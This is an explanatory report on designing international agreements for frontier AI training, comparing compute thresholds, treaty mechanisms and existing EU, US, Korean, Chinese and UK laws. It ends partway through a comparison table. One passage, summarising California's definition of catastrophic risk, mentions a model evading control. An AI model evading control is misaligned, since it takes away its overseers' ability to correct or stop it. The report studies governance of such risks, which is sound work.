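# International Agreements on Frontier AI Training: Harmonised Rules, Trade Linkage and Coexisting Legal Systems

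## What would a treaty on frontier AI training regulate, and what are the rival designs?

A treaty on frontier AI training would regulate how developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, a process that requires large amounts of computing power. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such treaties since 2023, but they disagree about the design. One school wants every state to apply the same rules, and wants states that don't to lose trade, chips or access to markets. The other expects states with different legal traditions, such as common law or Islamic law, to keep their own rules and accept only limited duties towards one another.

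The drafts concentrate on training because few organisations can train a frontier model, while a great many could run a copy of one. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running a finished model takes far less computing power than creating it. A rule on training therefore applies to a small number of developers, at a stage when regulators can still find them. The paper's own scheme covers only civilian AI and excludes whatever a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and his colleagues expect arms control to be slower, and in 2023 private firms did most of the leading work. The exclusion is still a large one, and a treaty would have to state whether it adopts it.

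### Training compute

An AI model of this kind is, in essence, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers call the same numbers weights, especially once training has settled their values. During training a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It compares the model's guess at each next token with the true one and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, and the unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common approximation is

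FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes its guess, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out the correction takes about twice as much computation, which adds four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and where a model uses only some of its parameters on any given token, only those parameters count.

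Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 5 × 10^25, FLOP. If each specialised chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run would take 16,000 chips about three months, or 1,000 chips about four years. Training on this scale is hard to hide, because chips are physical objects and come from a concentrated supply chain. This is much of the appeal of regulating compute.

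Most proposals therefore set a compute threshold and regulate training runs that exceed it, as some national laws already do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the proposed thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. The example run uses five times the compute of the highest threshold and about fifty thousand times that of the lowest, so the choice of threshold hardly affects developers at the frontier, though it matters a good deal to smaller ones.

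The threshold is only a first filter. More training compute has tended to bring more capability, but this pattern may not always hold, and capability is an imperfect guide to danger. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models as capable as those it once caught. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the figure, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues note disagreement over whether to count only the initial training or also later refinement and the compute spent running the model. If the limit were 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the example run would fall under it on initial training alone, but not if refinement added a tenth to the total and was counted.

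### What a standard could require

The mildest requirement is notice before training. Under the licensing scheme that Trager and colleagues sketch, the developer of the example run would tell its national regulator what training procedure, data and hardware it meant to use, and the regulator would have the technical means to check that the run took place on that hardware. Owners of data centres above a suggested cut-off of 1,000 high-end chips would also have to account for the chips they buy, refuse unlicensed customers, and report any customer who trains a frontier model.

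The developer or a third party does a risk assessment before the run starts to work out what harm the planned model could do. The weights also need protection, because a thief who copies the finished weights gets the benefit of the whole run and can remove the model's safety filters. A standard might require particular defences against theft, or only that an auditor find the defences adequate.

Outside testing is hard to define in a treaty. Evaluators can probe a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, but small changes in the wording of a test can change the result. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that does such testing, acknowledged in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily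 dangerous, because answering questions about biology does not show that it can help a novice make a weapon. He wants tests whose results would plainly justify an intervention. Miotti and Wasil would make developers responsible for supplying positive evidence of safety, though they concede that nobody can yet give the full demonstration they would like. Two states could therefore both promise "testing before release" and mean quite different things.

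Under an incident-reporting rule, a developer tells its government if someone steals a model's weights or if the model does something dangerous that the developer did not foresee, and that government tells the other member governments. A treaty can impose this duty alone, without the states agreeing on how the developer should have prevented the incident.

A ceiling on training is the most demanding requirement. Bilge's draft would reserve training runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any run above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The example run, at twice the upper limit, would be unlawful everywhere. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors would set the ceiling by level of risk instead of compute, and forbid development above it until adequate controls exist. A ceiling is a clear example of what lawyers call a substantive rule, which governs what a developer must or must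 not do, as distinct from a rule on procedure or on who enforces.

### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Once negotiators settle a text, governments can sign it. Signature ordinarily signals that a government means to join, and from then on the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty. In many countries the legislature has to approve ratification first, and signed treaties often stall at that stage. The treaty enters into force on the terms it sets, commonly after a certain number of states have ratified it.

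The treaty binds the state, but a company may well carry out the training run. The state therefore needs domestic law that applies to the company, and usually has to legislate, for example by passing a licensing statute or creating a criminal offence. Civil aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for licensing pilots, and national authorities issue the licences. The system can fail if a state does not pass the necessary law or does not enforce it.

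Trager and colleagues build their proposal around this difficulty. Under what they call jurisdictional certification, an International AI Organization would certify that a state regulates AI adequately, instead of certifying individual firms. The certifiers would assess the state's laws and its capacity to enforce them. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, which eases the worry that foreign inspectors might take a laboratory's secrets. States without the means to supervise developers could ask the organisation to monitor developers for them.

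No treaty can assume it will have an enforcer. Every state has a criminal law and some means of applying it to offenders. *The Coming of International Law and Peace* contrasts this with relations among sovereign states, which are bound only by restraints they have accepted. The closest thing to an exception is the United Nations Security Council, to which the International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a breach of nuclear safeguards. But the United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council could not coerce either of them over a training run. Other states would have to impose any penalty under their own laws.

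States can also consent in stages through a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves the detailed rules to later protocols, as the UN climate convention does. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend one for AI, with a wide scope and firm obligations from the outset on matters where states already converge. They include the firm obligations because many earlier framework conventions proved ineffective. Other writers doubt that states will ratify anything substantial soon and prefer voluntary codes and technical standards. The certification scheme does not strictly need a treaty either, since its force would come from national trade laws that refer to a common standard.

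### Harmonisation, coexistence and linkage

Suppose that a company in state A has completed the example run and wants to sell the model in state B.

Under harmonisation, A and B either make their substantive rules the same or hold all developers to the same minimum. The company has one rulebook if the rules are identical, but if the states share only a minimum standard, B may add a test of its own that the company must also pass. Aviation follows the second pattern, since many countries treat the ICAO standards as a baseline and ask more of foreign aircraft that enter their airspace.

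Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's approval of a product or developer without repeating the assessment, so a company licensed in one state doesn't need a second licence from the other. States can limit recognition to approvals that meet a common minimum standard. China's civil aviation law, for instance, treats foreign crew licences and airworthiness certificates as valid if the requirements for issuing them equal or exceed those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

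Equivalence tolerates more difference. B accepts A's different rules because they reach a comparable level of protection. A might test models in a government laboratory, for example, while B relies on private auditors and heavy liability for harm. Somebody has to decide whether the two are comparable, and a state that distrusts the judge will not be very reassured by a finding of equivalence.

Under coexistence, the states keep different rules and agree only on limited duties to one another, such as warning each other of stolen weights. B does not have to assess the quality of A's law, and it has to admit the model only if the agreement requires it.

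Linkage makes a benefit in one field, such as trade or chip supply, depend on compliance in another. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to it.

Wolfgang Friedmann, a professor of international law at Columbia University, drew a similar contrast in 1964 between an international law of coexistence and an international law of cooperation. The law of coexistence was the classical law, which regulated conflict between states and did little more than let them exist side by side. The law of cooperation was developing alongside it, without replacing it, as states found that joint institutions served their national interests better. Friedmann found no effective sanctions in the law of coexistence, but he found one in the law of cooperation.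 States could be excluded from the benefits that an international organisation provides, which is also the idea behind trade linkage.

McDougal and Reisman were not persuaded. In *The Changing Structure of International Law*, a 1965 review with the same title as Friedmann's book, they argued that an organisation that expelled members would put itself at risk, and that the benefits it offered were mostly marginal, since developing countries could often get aid more easily from a single donor government. They also noted that in bodies such as ICAO the member states have to apply the sanction. The objection about marginal benefits is weaker for advanced chips than it was for development aid, because chips have few suppliers. The other two apply fully to AI. McDougal and Reisman also suspected that "law of coexistence" was another name for the balance of power. That criticism does not quite fit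 the modern design, because states that keep their own rules still take on specific duties, some of which, such as incident reporting, Friedmann would have counted as cooperation.

### Two questions and four combinations

The dispute conflates whether states have the same rules with whether compliance is tied to some further benefit. These are separate questions, and existing regimes include all four combinations of answers.

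| | Compliance linked to other benefits | Compliance not linked |
|---|---|---|
| Same rules or same minimum | ICAO aviation standards: a state can bar airlines from countries whose safety oversight falls short | UN sales convention of 1980: uniform law for international sales contracts, with no trade penalty for staying out |
| Each state's own rules | Financial Action Task Force, against money laundering: assessors judge results and publicly list weak jurisdictions | Paris Agreement of 2015: each state sets its own climate target, and review works by dialogue |

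The Task Force fits its cell only roughly, because it has common recommendations but also assesses whether a country's system achieves eleven defined outcomes, which countries can reach by different legal routes.

The published proposals do not fit neatly into the cells either. Trager and colleagues want common minimums and trade restrictions, which puts them at the top left. Yet they reject "one-size-fits-all" regulation, would let governments choose their own regulatory mechanisms, and suggest assessing outcomes much as the Task Force does. The vaguer the minimums, the lower their scheme belongs in the left-hand column. Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention that could leave much to national choice, but they also suggest market access as an inducement to join. A single treaty can also treat different duties differently. For example, it could set a uniform ceiling on training,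 backed by chip controls, and add an incident-reporting duty that carries no trade penalty and leaves each state's safety law unchanged.

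## How different are the rules that states already have?

Existing laws require similar documents from developers, but they are much less alike in what a developer must do to make a model safe. By early December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and South Korea had all adopted safety duties for developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute. China regulates AI services offered to its public, regardless of how much compute went into them. The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier developers.

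| Law | Trigger | Main duties | When they apply | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Notice can fall due before training; the other duties follow the model through its life | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
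| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Framework from the start of training; transparency report at release | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | None (voluntary) | None for developers; the state sets criteria for outside auditors | Systems in operation | Government Operations Agency designates the auditors | None for developers |
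| New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents, send results to the ministry | Throughout the system's life | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |
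| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | A public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment, algorithm filing, content controls | Before public release | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
| United Kingdom | None | None; developers may volunteer for testing | By agreement | AI Security Institute | None |

### The European Union

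The EU's AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk once a model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds. On 16,000 chips, the example run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would pass that threshold after about 18 days of its three months. The developer would have to notify the Commission before then, because notice is due within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and a company planning a run of this size knows that in advance.

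The developer may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply to whoever places the model on the EU market, so a company that trained the model in Texas and sold it in France would have them too.

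Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. One that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, twice the size of the example run. The developer would therefore have no duties under the act, whatever its wealth or safety practices. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the total, so the duties would begin if the developer kept training the same model until its total compute had more than doubled. They also apply to a developer that has started a run and intends to exceed the threshold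 but has not yet done so.

The heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using a model internally. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish some basic information and report incidents, but the civil penalties clause mentions only the large ones.

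SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to each subject and then follow it, but doesn't set how safe a model has to be. The Attorney General can sue a developer that doesn't comply. Because a company can comply by following a modest framework but break the law by falling short of an ambitious one, developers have a reason to promise little. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, since customers and journalists can read the frameworks.

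The Act sets up no inspectorate, so the state relies heavily on insiders to report problems. Developers may not retaliate against employees who work on safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update those who use it monthly on the investigation.

An earlier, stricter version of the bill required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue test at $100 million, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Both provisions were changed to meet opponents' concerns.

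California returned to outside auditing in September 2026 with SB 813. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that a state agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. An auditor may accept a fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

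Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an earlier version of the bill gave them a reason to. If someone sued over an injury, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. The sponsor's press release, Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessment. The law provides for a market in assessments, but nobody yet knows whether developers will buy them.

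New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to SB 53. Both laws use a threshold of 10^26, so New York's law does not cover the example run either. The clearest differences are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and a supervisory office within the state's financial regulator.

### Could federal law replace the state laws?

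SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so an act of Congress could remove most of the obligations California places on the example developer's larger rivals. Congress had not passed such an act by 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

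The executive branch has also tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both moves and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's reply that neither a president nor the agency has the power to override state laws. The courts have had little chance to decide the question. Colorado, which faced suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, rewrote its AI Act before any court ruled.

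The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that comes closest to a national standard, would cover developers who train above 10^26 operations, so it would also miss the example run. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed turning that clause into a federal minimum so stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

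Like international harmonisation, the rewrite raises a choice between identical rules and a shared minimum, but within one country. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the panel Keith covered that companies need a consistent standard across all fifty states. A shared minimum would not guarantee one, because California could still require more.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who had not accepted the changes. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress but not the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain for that reason (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

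SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter, and developers can then follow those instead. A treaty might treat equivalent rules the same way, but under SB 53 only federal rules qualify. A developer that had reported an incident to the EU's AI Office would still have to report it to California.

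### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, with a decree that sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The example run is again too small to reach it. Above the threshold, a company has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have procedures for responding to safety incidents. A company that ignores a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any fines. Any force the duty has comes from the ministry's orders and from companies' wish to stay on good terms with it.

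China's rules do not depend on the amount of compute. The Interim Measures of 2023 apply to generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland, and a provider whose service could shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. If the example developer wanted to offer a chatbot to users in Shanghai, it would have to do both before launch. If it kept the model for its own researchers, the Measures would not apply, even if it used a hundred times the compute.

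The Chinese rules deal mostly with content and the service people use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a comparative study from an AI programme with Chinese and foreign members, lists later measures on labelling AI-generated material, on human-like chatbots and on agents. Chinese guidance on frontier risk looks more like Western safety frameworks, but it is not binding. The study cites the second version of a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published in July 2026.

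In Britain the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, so the example developer could decline. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 systems.

The example run therefore triggers a compute-based duty only in the EU. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would trigger one in the EU, California, New York and South Korea if the model reached their markets, though the full duties in the two American states would apply only if the developer also met the revenue test. The difference in thresholds affects models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a range that frontier developers move beyond as their runs grow.

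### Differences of form and of substance

Many of the other differences are in form. The EU put its duties in a regulation and the detail in a code of practice, while California left the detail to each developer's own framework. A company can give the AI Office largely the same framework that it posts on its website for California. A developer with a 15-day reporting deadline in one state and a 72-hour deadline in another can meet both by reporting everything within 72 hours.

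The rules differ in substance because they define harm differently. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. China's Measures protect political order as well as users. A developer assessing the same model under all three laws could therefore look for quite different things.

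California's SB 53 and the EU's code both provide for incident reporting, but they cover different incidents. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt. Under SB 53 this is not a critical safety incident, because unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that has signed the EU's code has five days to report a serious breach of this kind to the AI Office. If a treaty only required each jurisdiction to share its reports, Europe would be telling California about thefts that California's own developers might never report to it.

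The authorities also have different powers. The Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and the Chinese authorities can suspend a service. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty but cannot recall a model. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million, several hundred times the maximum for one violation in California.

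### Where the laws converge, and what none of them requires

Existing rules overlap on safety frameworks and incident reports. California and New York require both. The EU requires incident reports and expects a framework from companies that sign its code, and South Korea has a similar duty to manage risk. But this convergence may owe more to the companies than to the governments. The findings that open SB 53 note that such frameworks were already an industry practice among major developers. California's legislature made this practice mandatory and dropped the audits that opponents resisted. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the same governments will converge on a rule that costs developers much more.

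None of the laws in the table requires permission to train or sets a ceiling on training of the kind in Bilge's draft treaty. Under these laws, the example developer must at most notify the European Commission before it starts training, and it doesn't have to wait for an answer. The Chinese assessment is closest in effect to a permission requirement, since the authorities can keep a service from the public, but it applies at release. A treaty that licensed or capped training would therefore have no national rules to harmonise, and every party would have to write new ones.

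### The November 2026 comparative study

The World Internet Conference study covers far more countries but measures something different. It assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern the risks of frontier AI, as of 31 August 2026. For each country, researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions from public sources, mainly laws and official announcements. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and placed the country in one of five tiers on each, from S at the top to D. Each tier depends on fixed conditions, not a points total. The study counts tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

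Countries scored best on standard-setting and on monitoring risk signals, with 16 of the 24 in the top two tiers on each. Seven reached those tiers for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders, six for incident reporting, and five for controls on deployment. By group of indicators, countries were in the top tiers in 51% of assessments of their institutions, but in only 34% for technical safety and evaluation and 27% for accountability. Overall, high-income countries scored well above both the upper-middle-income group and the three poorer countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), two groups with similar scores.

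The tiers are a sensible measure of readiness but a poor way to compare rules, because they also depend on whether a country has put its rules into practice. To reach tier A on incident reporting, a country needs an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling one. A country that passed a strict reporting law in 2026 but had not yet used it would get a B. The figure of six therefore doesn't mean that only six countries have a reporting law.

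The researchers credited EU regulations separately to France, Germany and Italy, so the 24 countries do not represent 24 separate legal systems. They could also count state and provincial laws, so a Californian statute can raise the score of the United States. One indicator has "mutual recognition of certification" in its title, but a country can reach tier A on it without accepting anyone else's approval of an AI model. The country needs a record of cross-border investigations or cooperation, a ruling on a foreign provider, and either a channel for cross-border complaints or some review of foreign services. Fewer than 30% of the countries met these requirements.

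The study contains almost nothing about training. It defines frontier AI by capability, with no compute threshold, and none of its 130 questions concerns permission to start a training run or the amount of compute that triggers a duty. The closest questions cover training data and approval before deployment.

The researchers chose the countries partly by how much information each one publishes, and a "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched. They warn against extending the results to other countries, and they publish no ranking. The writing group comes from Chinese institutions and the conference, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. A Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-leads the programme, but the group's ties to Chinese institutions and companies are still a reason for others to repeat the exercise, which they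 can do using the published criteria.

The results on incident reporting still matter for a treaty because they cover practice as well as statutes. If all 24 countries promised to report AI incidents to one another, 18 would start without the full combination of channel, legal duty and experience in the study's criteria.

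## Do different legal traditions prevent states from accepting the same rule?

Legal tradition affects which treaties states join and on what conditions, but it has seldom stopped them from accepting the same substantive rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the same weapons in 193 states, including Britain (common law), Germany (civil law), Saudi Arabia (Islamic law) and China. It specifies what each state must achieve and leaves much of the legal implementation to national law. An agreement on AI training could do the same, though it would face constitutional and political obstacles in the United States, the European Union and China.

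Common-law courts treat earlier judgments as binding precedents, whereas civil-law systems start from written codes. Islamic law draws mainly on the Koran and the example of the Prophet Muhammad. China has codes in the civil-law style, but the Communist Party directs its courts and ministries, a feature of what comparative lawyers call socialist law.

### Legal traditions before international courts

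The political scientists Emilia Powell and Sara Mitchell argue that governments prefer an international court whose procedures resemble those of their own courts, because they can better predict how it will treat them.

*The international court of justice and the world's three legal systems* (Powell and Mitchell, 2007) found that civil-law states accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, more readily than common-law or Islamic-law states. Common-law states attach the most restrictions to their acceptance, and Islamic-law states keep to their commitments longest. *Legal Systems and Variance in the Design of Commitments* (Mitchell and Powell, 2009) found that the restrictions mostly exclude particular areas of international law. Civil-law states tend to accept the court's jurisdiction through multilateral treaties, while common-law and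 Islamic-law states prefer bilateral ones.

Only a third of all states accept the World Court's jurisdiction over their disputes in general, and 84% of those attach reservations that exclude or modify part of the commitment. Yet *Domestic legal traditions and state support for the World Court* (Mitchell and Powell, 2011) reports that close to 80% of all states have signed at least one treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to the court. Many governments that refuse an open-ended commitment to international judges will therefore accept one on a defined subject.

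The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, allows a more detailed comparison. In *The Creation and Expansion of the International Criminal Court*, Powell and Mitchell (2008) classified 194 states by legal tradition, mainly using the CIA's factbook. For each year from 1998 to 2004, they recorded whether each state had signed or ratified the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely a state of each type was to have ratified, first from tradition alone and then with controls for democracy, military spending and the rule of law.

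| Legal tradition | Probability of ratification, tradition alone | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Civil law | 41% | 39% |
| Common law | 38% | 40% |
| Mixed | 21% | 32% |
| Islamic law | 12% | 20% |

The gap between civil-law and Islamic-law states narrowed from 29 percentage points to 19 when the controls were added, although missing data also removed more than half of the observations. Military spending made a bigger difference than tradition in the same model, with the probability of ratification falling from 39% at the lowest level of spending to 4% at the US level. For signature alone, the differences between traditions were not statistically significant with the controls.

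The study's classification is rough. Namibia, one of the five "Islamic-law" states that had ratified by 2004, is a mostly Christian country without an Islamic legal system, and the appendix lists Kenya as both a common-law and a mixed-law state. Reclassifying Namibia would widen the gap, so the error does not explain the result. A more serious problem for applying the study to AI agreements is that it puts China in the mixed-law group with Japan, Israel and Botswana. It has no category for socialist law, so it cannot estimate that tradition's effect.

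Common-law states are also more reluctant to commit to human rights treaties. In *Why Commit?*, Simmons ranked countries by how fully they had committed to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, from staying out to accepting every optional obligation, and found that common-law states committed less. She attributes this to their reliance on precedent, since a treaty is a form of legislation that intrudes on law judges have built up case by case. The effect weakened when she looked only at countries that had already joined. Among those countries, the ones with the most influence over the drafting were far more willing to accept the optional obligations, which is a reason to involve both the United States and China in writing an AI agreement from the start.

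None of this research concerns rules about technology. A human rights treaty exposes a government to outside judgment and gives it little in return, whereas under an AI agreement each government would restrict its own developers in exchange for other governments restricting theirs. The estimates are also averages over nearly two hundred states, while a training agreement would depend on a handful. The findings apply most directly to an AI treaty's provisions on disputes. A state might accept a compute threshold but refuse to let an unfamiliar kind of court decide whether it had complied.

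### How drafters fit one duty into several systems

Negotiators also have different drafting habits. Mitchell and Powell (2011) argue in *The rational design of state commitments to international courts* that national styles of contract carry over into treaties. Common-law contracts tend to be longer than civil-law contracts and to deal with every contingency. American negotiators may therefore want a page of definitions where French negotiators would accept a general principle.

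At the Rome negotiations, delegates disagreed over the guilty plea. In common-law countries a valid plea ends the trial with a conviction, but a civil-law judge can still weigh the evidence and acquit. Powell and Mitchell report that a proposal using neither side's terminology won immediate support. Article 65 of the Rome Statute allows judges to convict on an admission of guilt but does not require them to. The compromise covered only two traditions, since Islamic law had little influence on the text.

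The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on obligations of result, which specify what a state must achieve and let it choose the means. Article VII, an implementing clause, requires each party to turn the treaty into domestic law "in accordance with its constitutional processes". A party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, with criminal penalties that also apply to its nationals abroad. It must designate a national authority to deal with other parties, and report its measures to the organisation that oversees the convention. The article leaves the sentences, the courts and the choice of ministry to each state. The TRIPS agreement on intellectual property gives governments similar freedom to choose their methods.

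In 2003, six years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, fewer than half of its member states had reported legislation covering the key areas, so the members adopted an action plan to help and press the rest.

A treaty can avoid relying on national legal categories by defining things by what they do or what they are for. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose, so a laboratory can't escape the ban by inventing a new compound. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 defines a computer system as a device that processes data automatically under a program, which covers phones designed since. An AI treaty could likewise define training as computation that changes a model's weights. That definition would apply whether national law treated the model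 as a product, a service or research.

The Budapest Convention allows more variation than the chemical weapons treaty. All parties must make unauthorised access to a computer a crime, but each may add conditions, for instance that the intruder broke through a security measure. One party may therefore be able to prosecute someone who enters an unprotected server without permission, while another may not. Parties must also hold companies liable for certain offences, but the liability can be criminal, civil or administrative, because some legal systems do not recognise crimes by companies. Flexibility about the type of liability would suit an AI treaty well, since most frontier developers are companies and the penalty needs to deter them, whatever its legal type.

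Reservations let a state join a treaty without accepting every provision. The Budapest Convention lists the reservations it permits and rules out all others. One is for federal states whose central government lacks power over some matters, and the United States has used it. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but states have still set their own conditions. The American implementing statute, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

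Neumayer (2005), in *Qualified Ratification*, offers two views of treaty reservations. They may be a legitimate way to accommodate differences between countries that take their obligations seriously, or they may weaken the treaty. Hill (2016), in *Avoiding Obligation*, found evidence for the second view in human rights treaties. Governments were more likely to enter reservations when their domestic standards were laxer than the treaty's and when their courts were likely to enforce it. *Reserving Rights*, which examined ten human rights treaties provision by provision, found more reservations to precise, demanding provisions that required domestic action. A rule on AI training would be that kind of provision. Its drafters could allow reservations on which body approves assessors but forbid them on the threshold or the need for an assessment.

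### One clause in three systems

Suppose a treaty requires each party to ensure that no training run above 10^25 FLOP starts in its territory without an independent assessment. A company wants to start the example run, which is five times that threshold.

The EU would probably use a regulation, which applies in all 27 member states without separate national statutes. An amendment to the AI Act could require the company to obtain a report from an accredited assessor before training, and could empower the Commission to stop the run and impose a fine. The amendment would also have to widen the Act's scope, because its present duties may not cover a model that the company trained in Sweden but never placed on the EU market.

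In the United States, Congress could pass a statute that forbids unassessed training runs, requires the Commerce Department to approve the auditors, and lets the department ask a federal court to halt a run. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, so judges would decide for themselves what "independent" meant unless Congress defined the term or expressly told the department to define it.

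Congress could instead choose a liability rule, making a developer that skipped the assessment pay for any harm its model caused. This would fit the American habit of regulating through lawsuits, but it would not fulfil the treaty. If waiting for an assessor would cost a developer $200 million and it sees a 1% chance of a $10 billion judgment, its expected damages are $100 million, so it saves money by going ahead. Nobody would have a claim until someone was hurt, and a developer can't pay damages beyond what it owns. Liability could still support a prohibition, for example by making auditors liable for careless reports.

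China would probably require administrative approval. The company would submit its plans and an assessment from a designated technical institute, and a ministry would grant or refuse a permit. China already uses such permits to control chemical production under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its licensing law doesn't let ministries create new types of permit through their own rules, so either the State Council (China's cabinet) would have to issue a regulation or the legislature would have to pass a law.

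| | EU regulation | US statute | Chinese approval |
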